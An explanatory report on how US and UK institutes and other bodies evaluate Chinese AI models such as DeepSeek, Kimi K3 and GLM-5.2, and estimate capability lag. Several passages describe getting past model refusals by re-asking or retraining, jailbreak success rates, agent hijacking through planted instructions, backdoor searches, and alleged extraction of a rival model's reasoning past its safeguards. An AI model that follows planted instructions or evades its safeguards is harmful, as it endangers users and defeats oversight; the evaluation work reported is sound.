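# Foreign intelligence on rival frontier AI and its use in civilian AI warning

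## Foreign AI intelligence and the institutes that could use it

Foreign AI intelligence is information about what another country's AI laboratories have built and are building, what chips they have, and what they or their government intend to do with the results. Governments want it partly for safety. A model that can break into company networks or help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whoever trained it, and defenders need time to prepare. Two civilian institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), test how dangerous particular models are. Neither gathers secrets, and both usually see a Chinese model only when the public does.

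Kimi K3 is a typical case. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They had the safeguards switched off for the American models in the comparison, which normally takes the developer's help, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

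### The institutes and the agencies

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it in June 2025, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026). By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its assessments of Chinese models carry the name CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, comparisons of US and foreign systems, and searches for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model.

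The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

UK AISI also dates from 2023 and is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, meaning those at or near the highest capability of their time. Some of its tests are question sets that a computer can mark. Others put a model in a simulated company network and measure how far it gets, or compare how well people do a laboratory task with and without the model's help.

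The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ intercept communications, and other intelligence agencies recruit human sources or take satellite pictures that stay classified. CAISI instead works through voluntary agreements with developers. If a foreign developer hasn't signed one, CAISI has little to work from beyond the public release.

Intelligence agencies and the institutes also differ in audience and secrecy. An agency writes for ministers, commanders and officials with a security clearance, and it guards its reports because a leak can expose the source. The institutes have written mostly for people without a clearance, such as network defenders, software companies and legislators. Even their advice to the top of government can be public. Downing Street published UK AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the day after it was dated.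 But UK AISI withholds the details of its most hazardous test tasks, since they could help an attacker.

Intelligence agencies and civilian AI institutes were never fully separate, and they became less so in 2026. The UK government's founding document for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that only governments could run national security evaluations, because these need very sensitive knowledge. Adam Beaumont, who served as the institute's interim director, had been GCHQ's Chief AI Officer (UK government, *Interim Director*). In the United States, the NSA has taken a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

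CAISI has moved closer to the White House and now shares less with the public. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed reports in June that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. Two assessments of Chinese models still came out in July. By November, ABC News reported, the centre had stopped publishing its research and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already described a plan to transfer three of its senior people. If CAISI does not resume publishing, its findings will reach much the same readers as an intelligence agency's, but CAISI will not have such an agency's sources to draw on.

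### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, often hundreds of billions of them. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and every request passes through the developer's computers. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, block certain answers, ban a customer or withdraw the model.

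Publishing the weights ends all of this. The developer can delete the file from its own site, but copies remain on private machines that nobody monitors. The published model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but users can often remove this safeguard with further training. Sometimes retraining is unnecessary. In tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. UK AISI says that publishing the weights of models with dangerous capabilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse.

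The same post lists benefits of releasing the weights. Users can run an open-weight model without sending data to anyone and adapt it to their own work, and some safety research is impossible without the weights. Foreign evaluators benefit too. To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) ran the model on rented cloud chips and checked its set-up by reproducing one of the developer's own scores. Although released weights can't be recalled, their release gives a foreign institute its best chance to examine the model.

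### The developers, and the word "adversary"

Most of the foreign models in question come from a small group of Chinese companies. Governments in several countries assessed DeepSeek in 2025, and CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested as of May 2026. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models, and Moonshot AI makes the Kimi series. Z.ai, founded in 2019 as Zhipu AI by Tsinghua University researchers, makes the GLM series. In Shanghai, the start-up MiniMax builds models for text, speech and video, and StepFun makes the Step series of language and multimodal models.

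US official documents call such systems "adversary" AI. The word appears in NIST's description of CAISI's duties, and Lutnick used it when he presented the 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". This policy term reflects Washington's view of the Chinese state rather than a finding about a given company's intentions.

Beijing has the same problem in reverse, and in one respect it is harder. The most capable models on UK AISI's tests have consistently been closed, and the leading closed models are American, so a Chinese institute cannot download them and run them on chips of its choosing, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips. China is building up its own testing. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the authorities had begun work on a state-led safety benchmark. That benchmark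 will be of limited use on American models whose owners will not hand them over.

### What counts as a warning

A warning can be defined as a credible notice, given to someone able to act on it, that a particular actor has or will probably soon have a particular dangerous capability, with an estimate of when the danger will arrive. The notice is credible if the evidence is good enough to justify acting before the danger is plain to everyone. Defenders need a named capability and a threshold, such as "can take over a weakly defended company network unaided", to know what to defend, and a date to know how fast to act.

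Warning time is then a simple difference:

warning time = date the danger arrives − date of the credible notice

A warning is useful when it comes far enough ahead of the danger to leave time for a response. If the danger is misuse of downloaded weights, the warnings about the Chinese models of summer 2026 left little or no time. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June. CAISI (2026) reports finishing its assessment of that model on 8 July and publishing it on 17 July. Anyone who saw the assessment as soon as it was finished was therefore warned 22 days after the release, and the public was warned 31 days after. For Kimi K3, the warning came four days before the planned release of the weights, but seven days after Moonshot opened its own service. No published evaluation can give much earlier warning if testing starts at release.

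*Red Lines*, a June 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, criticized the Commerce Department for publishing only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months late. It called for publication within 72 hours of a model's release. That would shorten the delay, but for any model released with its weights, the assessment would still come after the weights were public.

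Three other kinds of statement often pass for warnings.

Capability tests measure what a model can do now. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one run out of ten. The strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps. These results hold for the models, tools and computing budget tested, on a network without active defenders.

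A forecast estimates what a model, or its successor, may do later. UK AISI writes that its trends report "should not be read as a forecast". Forecasts can nonetheless provide positive warning time, and one method needs no information from inside China. It starts from the capability lag, the months between the release of a leading model and that of a rival that does equally well on the same tests. UK AISI found that, on cyber tasks, recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. The US government's AI strategy of July 2025, which an archive of AI policy documents reproduces as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), rests on similar reasoning. It calls the risks in American frontier models a likely preview of what foreign adversaries will soon possess.

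UK AISI saw an unusually large jump in cyber capability in two closed models in April 2026. If the lag of four to seven months holds, open-weight models would match them between August and November. UK AISI cautions, however, that its measured gap does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. A laboratory could break the pattern by finding a faster method or keeping its best model private, and past release dates would not show that it had done so.

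CNAS objects to the emphasis on lag for a different reason. A Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign by itself threatens American security whether or not an American system is better, so CNAS wants risk stated in absolute terms. This seems right for setting the threshold in a warning, but the lag still helps estimate when a rival will cross it.

Testing a model gives only weak evidence of its owner's intent. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits (code that turns a software flaw into a break-in), which could reflect carelessness, a commercial preference for fewer refusals, or a wish to arm attackers. A planted backdoor would be stronger evidence, and CAISI's duties include looking for one. CNAS's view that the gravest risks come from the political system behind the models rests on evidence about the Chinese party-state, which benchmarks cannot provide.

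### Four kinds of evidence

Civilian institutes, like companies and university researchers, have their own evidence from testing released models. This evidence is direct and others can repeat the tests, but it does not cover models still inside the laboratory. The results are closer to a minimum than a maximum, because a tester who puts more effort and computing into elicitation, or bringing out a model's best performance, may get more from the same weights. UK AISI thinks its own set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models for this reason. Tests can also correct a developer's claims. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading US models, while CAISI, using some test tasks that it keeps private, put it about eight months behind.

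Anyone with the time and the languages can use open sources such as scientific papers, stock exchange filings, job advertisements, procurement notices and commercial satellite pictures. They can show a laboratory's money, people, methods and sometimes its plans. Because Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, CAISI (2026) could add to its technical findings that the company had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and was planning a second listing in Shanghai. Missing information is harder to interpret. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese developers and found a published safety result for only 31, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested many of the others without publishing the results.

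Businesses that deal with foreign laboratories, knowingly or not, hold records of those dealings. An AI company logs who uses its models, how much and for what. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, requires many outputs, so a rival that distils a closed model leaves traces in those logs. In principle, the traces could show which skills the rival is trying to copy, months before its model appears, but they cannot show how well the copying worked. The companies also decide what to share, and they have commercial reasons to portray foreign rivals as thieves.

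Intelligence agencies hold the secret intelligence. An intercepted message or a source inside a laboratory could reveal the test scores of an unreleased model, the start of a large training run, or a ministry's request for a military version. Secret intelligence is the most likely of the four to reveal intent and concealment. But it comes in fragments, sources can be mistaken or lying, and an analyst may need an institute's skills to tell whether a reported score is meaningful. The 2025 action plan recommended collecting and distributing intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, with CAISI among the bodies involved.

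The last three kinds all include evidence about chips. Filings and satellite pictures can reveal a new data centre, the records of chip makers and cloud companies show sales and rentals, and agencies can track smuggled hardware. Together these help set an upper limit on the size of the model a laboratory could train, but they don't show how good it will be. A released model is a poor guide to how large a model its developer could train. CNAS notes that Zhipu's GLM-5 is compatible with chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but this doesn't show what hardware Zhipu used to train it.

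## What governments concluded about DeepSeek in 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a reasoning model called R1 and said it matched the best American models at a fraction of their cost. The US government had not expected it. Over the following months intelligence services, a congressional committee, an unnamed US official and CAISI all assessed the company, and nearly all their conclusions were unfavourable.

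The investigators examined different things, so their conclusions are not repeated confirmations of one finding. Some inspected DeepSeek's phone app, which sends what users type to the company's computers. CAISI ran the downloadable weights on machines it chose. Others investigated where the company got its chips and whom it worked for, which can't be learned by testing a model.

### The app and its users' data

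South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) oversees cybersecurity as well as gathering intelligence. It wrote to ministries on 3 February about precautions with generative AI and warned the public against R1 on 9 February, as Kim (2025) reported in *South Korean intel agency warns against DeepSeek privacy risks*. The NIS had run technical checks on DeepSeek, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kimchi Origin*. The NIS found that the app collected keystroke patterns, which can identify a person, communicated with Chinese companies' servers and shared personal information with advertisers without restriction. It also objected that DeepSeek used everything people typed as training data, according to The Edge Malaysia's *South Korean spy agency says DeepSeek 'excessively' collects personal data* (2025).

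NIS staff asked DeepSeek sensitive questions in more than one language. When they asked in Korean where kimchi comes from, it described a food full of Korean culture and history. When they asked in Chinese, it said the dish came from China, The Asia Business Daily reported.

The NIS needed no secret source for these findings. Anyone can read the terms of service, under which South Koreans' data sit on servers in China and the Chinese government can request them. A technician can record much of what an app sends over a network, and anyone can ask the app the kimchi question in a minute. South Korea's civilian data regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, independently reached part of the same conclusion. It announced on 24 April that DeepSeek had passed user information and prompts to companies in China and the United States without consent (Lee and Yim, 2025, *South Korea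 says DeepSeek transferred user data, prompts without consent*). DeepSeek did not immediately respond. The app had been out of South Korean app stores since February, pending a review. DeepSeek says openly that it uses "secure servers located in the People's Republic of China", as quoted in Fortune's *China’s DeepSeek is no longer on South Korea’s app stores* (2025).

The Czech National Cyber and Information Security Agency warned against DeepSeek's products in July, citing weak protection of users' data and the company's exposure to Chinese law. The agency is a cyber defence body rather than an intelligence service, and outsiders can check both concerns themselves. In November Taiwan's National Security Bureau, the island's main intelligence agency, reported its tests of what data DeepSeek and several other Chinese chatbots collected and what answers they gave. Outsiders can run such tests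 too, but a later inspector may not find what the Taiwanese or the South Koreans found, because a developer can quickly change an app, though not model weights that someone has already downloaded.

In the United States, Congress was the first to raise the data question. In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a bipartisan report of 16 April 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. The committee did not test this claim itself but relied on DeepSeek's privacy policy, press reports and private security firms. One of those firms, Feroot Security, had found links to China Mobile in the code of DeepSeek's web login page.

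The House Select Committee on the CCP acknowledged that the extent of the data transmission "remains unconfirmed". Three paragraphs later it called it "evident" that DeepSeek's website and app were a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering. Its evidence supports the first statement, because code on a login page shows that a connection exists but not how much data passed through it or whether anyone in the Chinese government read any.

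The same limit applies to the South Korean and Czech findings, since the terms of service and Chinese law establish only that the state *could* obtain the data. In June, a senior State Department official went further, telling Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, but gave no evidence in public. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, which reprints the Reuters story, notes that DeepSeek did not respond to questions about its privacy practices.

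### CAISI's tests of the models

CAISI published its evaluation on 30 September. It tested DeepSeek's R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's best model. It compared them with four US models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the four, only gpt-oss is open-weight. The tests covered 19 benchmarks, 13 of them for performance, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

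CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of sending prompts to the company's service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). The results therefore describe the models without any filter that DeepSeek adds on its own servers, and anyone else with the weights can repeat the public tests. But the evaluation did not test the app, so it is not evidence for or against what the South Koreans and the committee alleged about user data.

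**Performance.** The best US model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks. Ticong gives scores for two of the benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, V3.1 scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to repair real faults in open-source software, V3.1 scored 55% and the leading US models scored between 63% and 67%. So in September 2025 DeepSeek was far behind at hacking but only moderately behind at repairing software. In 2026, CAISI tested V4 Pro, a much stronger DeepSeek model.

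**Cost.** DeepSeek was famous for low prices, and CAISI disputed that they made it cheap to use. GPT-5-mini performed about as well as V3.1 on the 13 performance benchmarks and cost 35% less on average. The reasoning depends on what one counts. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text, so

cost of a finished task = price per token × tokens used, failed attempts included

and a model with a low price can still be dear if it needs many more tokens. If the American model costs 35% less, then DeepSeek's costs roughly 54% more (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54), and not 35% more, as MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, had it. The comparison is also narrow. It pairs DeepSeek's best model with one small US model that happened to perform alike, and doesn't show that US models in general are cheaper.

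An agent is a model that acts through software tools, for instance by reading a user's email and sending replies. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a message telling it to forward the user's passwords. A robust agent ignores the planted text and carries on with its task. In an earlier account of such testing, NIST described using AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank, and gives the agent tools to use in each.

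In the 2025 evaluation, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the US frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on login credentials. The underlying rates are more informative than the ratio, which grows quickly when the lower rate is near zero. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for US models. The 12-fold figure compares R1-0528 with GPT-5 and Opus 4, both closed models. For gpt-oss, CAISI made the much weaker finding that it was at least as robust as every DeepSeek model. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a difference between expensive closed models and open-weight ones rather than between American and Chinese models.

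A jailbreak is a way of wording a prompt that gets a model past its trained refusals. With one common technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Openness alone can't explain the difference, because gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, did not share DeepSeek's weakness in this test.

Private researchers had found much the same at the start of the year. In January the security firm Palo Alto Networks used basic jailbreaks to get phishing emails, malware and instructions for a Molotov cocktail out of R1, and the start-up Enkrypt AI obtained harmful content in 45% of its tests, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025). Axios added that US models can be jailbroken too. Enkrypt used different tests, so its 45% does not contradict CAISI's 94%. Both figures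 measure how often the models complied, not how well they did the task, and a model may comply with a request for malware but write it badly. Retraining can often remove an open-weight model's refusals anyway, so the jailbreaking result matters most to a business that offers DeepSeek to its customers and relies on those refusals.

**State narratives.** DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models. Ticong reports that on one set of questions, V3.1 went along with such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2% to 3% for the US models. CAISI ran the weights itself, so the tendency must be in the model, not only in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

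In its April report, the committee said that DeepSeek altered or suppressed its answers on sensitive topics in 85% of cases, a figure much higher than CAISI's. The endnote points to a list of 1,156 censored questions that Promptfoo, a software company, had put online. Promptfoo counted suppressed answers to questions on topics that Beijing considers sensitive, whereas CAISI counted false or misleading party claims in the answers, so both figures can be right. Results also depend on which questions are asked. CAISI enlarged its question set when it later evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and R1-0528 then agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese. NIST warns that scores from the two versions of the question set are not comparable.

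In November, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described a later study by outside testers of the code that DeepSeek writes (FDD 2025). The company's top model normally wrote code about as secure as that of its nearest Western rivals, but its code got much worse when the request contained wording that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, especially about repressed minorities. CAISI's separate categories would have missed this problem, because neither a coding benchmark nor a set of political questions tests the two together.

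Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, though downloads are a rough measure of adoption, since one person may download a model several times and never use it. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many models, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the US open-weight model had in its first month, according to Ticong.

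CAISI tested only what DeepSeek had already published. Its listed findings do not cover how DeepSeek trained its models, which chips it used to train them, or what it had in development. CAISI also did not report finding a backdoor.

### Lutnick's presentation and the critics

Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the results as a national victory. He said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," and that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI, which did the testing, had been more careful. In passages that MeriTalk quotes, it called its results preliminary, said that some of its measurements were "known to have methodological limitations", and denied asserting that any model was superior "on any specific task or in general". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, which is a small basis for a statement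 about foreign AI.

Lutnick's version also fits poorly with the committee's. The committee's April report opened with an unnamed American AI executive's estimate that the US led by about three months. The committee treated DeepSeek as a threat because it was so close behind, whereas Lutnick in September presented its weakness as the danger. Neither the executive nor Lutnick gave a measurement of the gap. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a response from Congress that CAISI had confirmed "what people have long warned".

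The sharpest criticism came from Eric Hartford, a developer who makes "uncensored" open models and so has a stake in the matter. Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called NIST's evaluation a political hit piece that blurred three situations. People who use DeepSeek's app send their prompts to China. People who download the weights and run them at home send nothing to anyone. For people who use an outside hosting company, privacy depends on that company. Hartford argued that NIST warned of national security risks while counting downloads as evidence of spread, and so encouraged readers to think that the weights themselves spy on people. Hartford invites readers to run the model and monitor the network to see that no data leaves the machine.

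CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's weights are easy to hijack. It did not report that the weights spy, so Hartford's argument is a good answer to a charge CAISI did not make. Downloading the weights does not remove the weakness CAISI found. If a firm runs V3.1 on its own computers and connects it to the company's email, an attacker can still try to hijack it by sending a message. Hartford's point about the public reaction is stronger, because "adversary AI" and "national security" do suggest that the files themselves are dangerous.

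Some of Hartford's other objections are right and some are wrong. Hartford said that CAISI had made no comparison with other open models, but gpt-oss was one of the four US models. Still, one open-weight American model is a weak basis for comparison, and testing Meta's Llama or the French company Mistral's models would have helped to show whether the security gap depends on a model's nationality or its openness. Hartford also complained that CAISI gave no method for its cost figures, but the report has an appendix on token costs. CAISI did use private benchmarks, which outsiders can't repeat, though the main performance scores come from public ones. It didn't test whether American models favour American official views, so its results show that DeepSeek leans further towards the Chinese Communist Party's line than US models do, but not which models are more biased overall.

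### Copying, chips and the Chinese military

The rest of the committee's report concerned how DeepSeek had built its models. The committee judged it "highly likely" that the company had distilled American models in breach of their owners' terms. It relied on meetings with US industry leaders, who spoke of "high confidence", and on a letter from OpenAI, which it quotes in part and keeps on file. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. OpenAI, which competes with DeepSeek, is the only party with the logs that could prove this.

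Republicans and Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP then described this finding differently. The Republican majority's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), stated the misuse of US material as fact. The Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) kept the word "likely".

The committee adopted SemiAnalysis's estimate of at least 60,000 Nvidia chips and wrote that DeepSeek "appears" to use tens of thousands that are now under export restrictions. A chip that is restricted now may have been legal to sell when DeepSeek bought it. The committee also wrote that Singapore had charged three people over the illegal export of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. This goes beyond its source, a Reuters report on a fraud case that local media had linked to such chips.

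*The Select* (2025), the newsletter of the House Select Committee on the CCP, went further again. Its 25 April issue announced that DeepSeek had obtained Nvidia chips through shell companies and that its tools had helped Chinese military research institutes. The text of *DeepSeek Unmasked* contains neither claim.

In a Reuters interview of 23 June, a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously about US government information, said that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" help to China's armed forces and intelligence services and would probably continue to do so. The official said this support went "above and beyond" letting the army use the open models. According to the official, DeepSeek had provided technology services to research institutions of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry.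 The official also said that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of Nvidia's restricted H100 chips, had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls, and was seeking remote access to US chips in data centres there.

The official said only that DeepSeek "sought to" evade export controls and declined to say whether it had succeeded, but the headline presented the evasion as fact. At the time, Chinese companies could in most cases legally use chips in another country remotely, as NDTV reported in the article's text.

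The procurement records are the easiest evidence for outsiders to check, but Reuters was unable to verify them. Even a complete set would leave doubt about DeepSeek's involvement, because an army hospital that asks suppliers for "DeepSeek" may only want the free weights installed. The official's claim of willing support needs different evidence, such as a contract or a message from inside the company. FDD analysts have since traced DeepSeek's role in modernizing the PLA's health services, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. That supports the claim of military use but doesn't show how much DeepSeek itself did to bring it about.

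DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about chips or shell companies, and China's foreign and commerce ministries did not respond. Nvidia contradicted the official, saying that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and not H100s. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying that its sales were legal. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban, but far fewer than the 50,000 that an American AI executive had alleged. The US government had not put DeepSeek on any trade blacklist, which may reflect the trade dispute with China as much as any doubt about the evidence.

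More evidence came out in January 2026. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports that Representative John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, wrote to Lutnick that Nvidia's own documents showed it had given DeepSeek extensive technical help in 2024. Moolenaar did not accuse Nvidia of knowing about military use. In the passages that LexisNexis carries, his letter said that there was no public sign of such use when Nvidia provided the help, and that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary customer.

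### CAISI and the intelligence agencies

Nothing public indicates that CAISI used intelligence about DeepSeek. It could have reached every finding in its release from the model weights, published prices, download and query counts, and its own tests. It did not address the subjects where secret sources would have helped most, such as the company's dealings with the Chinese military.

An intelligence agency may still have contributed indirectly, by helping to write a hacking test. CAISI built some of its private benchmarks with academic institutions and "other federal agencies", which the release does not name. Its duties, as NIST lists them, also include working with the Intelligence Community to develop evaluation methods and conduct evaluations, although the evaluations CAISI leads itself are unclassified. Help with a test would have given CAISI expertise, but no information about what DeepSeek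 was doing.

Either the official's claims or CAISI's results could be wrong without affecting the other. V3.1 scores 40% on Cybench whether or not DeepSeek works for the PLA. They also matter for different decisions. Congress has since banned the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, according to The Cipher Brief. The evidence on hijacking and data storage would justify that ban by itself. To justify putting the company on a trade blacklist, the government would need the claims about chips and the PLA to be right.

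None of these bodies published anything on DeepSeek's unreleased models. Carlos Perez, of the security firm TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that outsiders have "limited visibility" into non-public Chinese models, and that the real gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

| Body (2025) | Question asked | Type of evidence | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's NIS, February | What does the app do with users' data, and do its answers change with the language? | Inspection of the app, its terms of service, trial questions | Largely. The civilian regulator confirmed transfers without consent |
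| House Select Committee, April | Where do the data go, and how did DeepSeek build its models? | Press reports, private researchers, company records, a letter from OpenAI | In part. The letter and some company records are not public |
| US State Department official, June | Does DeepSeek help the Chinese military and evade export controls? | Undisclosed government information, PLA procurement records | Hardly. Reuters could not verify the records |
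| Czech cyber agency, July | Are DeepSeek's products safe to use? | Data handling, Chinese law | Largely |
| CAISI, September | How capable, costly, secure and widely used are the released models? | Tests on the weights, prices, download and query counts | Mostly. The private benchmarks are the exception |
| Taiwan's National Security Bureau, November | What data do Chinese chatbots collect, and what do they answer? | Its own tests of the apps | In principle, as long as the apps stay the same |

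## Testing a foreign model after its release

In 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones benchmark by benchmark. By May 2026 it was also combining each model's results into one score and expressing the gap between Chinese and American models in months. A lag in months is easier to act on than separate benchmark scores, but estimates of the lag for a single Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, range from two to eight months, mostly because the testers chose different tests.

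### From test results to months

The tester starts by running many models, old and new, on a shared set of benchmarks. CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models to place V4 Pro. The results fill a grid with a row for each model and a column for each task, and each cell records whether the model solved the task.

Averaging each row would mislead, because tasks differ greatly in difficulty and not every model has attempted all of them. CAISI therefore adapts item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Before an exam nobody knows how able each student is or how hard each question is, but a statistician can estimate both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats the models as students and the tasks as questions. The probability p that a model solves a task is then

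p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. The chance approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty, and zero as it falls below. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole grid. For V4 Pro, CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain.

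When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty drops out of the comparison. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so the ratio between two models' odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI publishes the abilities on a stretched scale, like that of chess ratings, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds:

ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest US model in the comparison, scored 1260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^1.15, or about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time (14 ÷ 15). If V4 Pro solves a harder task only 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time.

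To convert points into months, CAISI looks for the date when American models first reached V4 Pro's level. OpenAI's GPT-5, which performed similarly, came out about eight months before V4 Pro, and CAISI takes that interval as the lag. CAISI also draws a straight line through each country's record-setting models, those that scored higher than every earlier model from that country. The lines start at the release of OpenAI's o1, when leading models began to support reasoning, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In the V4 Pro assessment, the American line ran roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

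Each of the two scores has a margin of error of 28 points. The American frontier had risen by some 460 points in about eight months, or nearly 60 points a month, so 28 points correspond to only about two weeks of progress. A larger source of doubt is the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability. If it could, the ratio between two models' odds of success would be the same on every task. V4 Pro's results were much more uneven. It came close to GPT-5.5 at repairing software on SWE-bench Verified (74% against 81%) but fell far behind on PortBench, which tests rewriting a program in another programming language (44% against 78%). Distillation is one possible reason for such uneven scores. The eight-month gap is therefore an average over skills in which V4 Pro was nearly level and others in which it was well behind.

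### Why DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed

DeepSeek's technical report showed V4 Pro roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both about two months old at the time. But Opus 4.6 scored 999 on CAISI's scale, which means its odds of solving a given task were about three times V4 Pro's.

The two sides' reports could both be accurate. V4 Pro did very well on well-known public tests of science and mathematics. It scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against GPT-5.5's 96%, and both models scored 96% on a university's mathematics competition. Its weak results came on benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported. It scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against GPT-5.5's 79%, and 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hard hacking puzzles, against GPT-5.5's 71%. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on the hacking puzzles from a subset of them.

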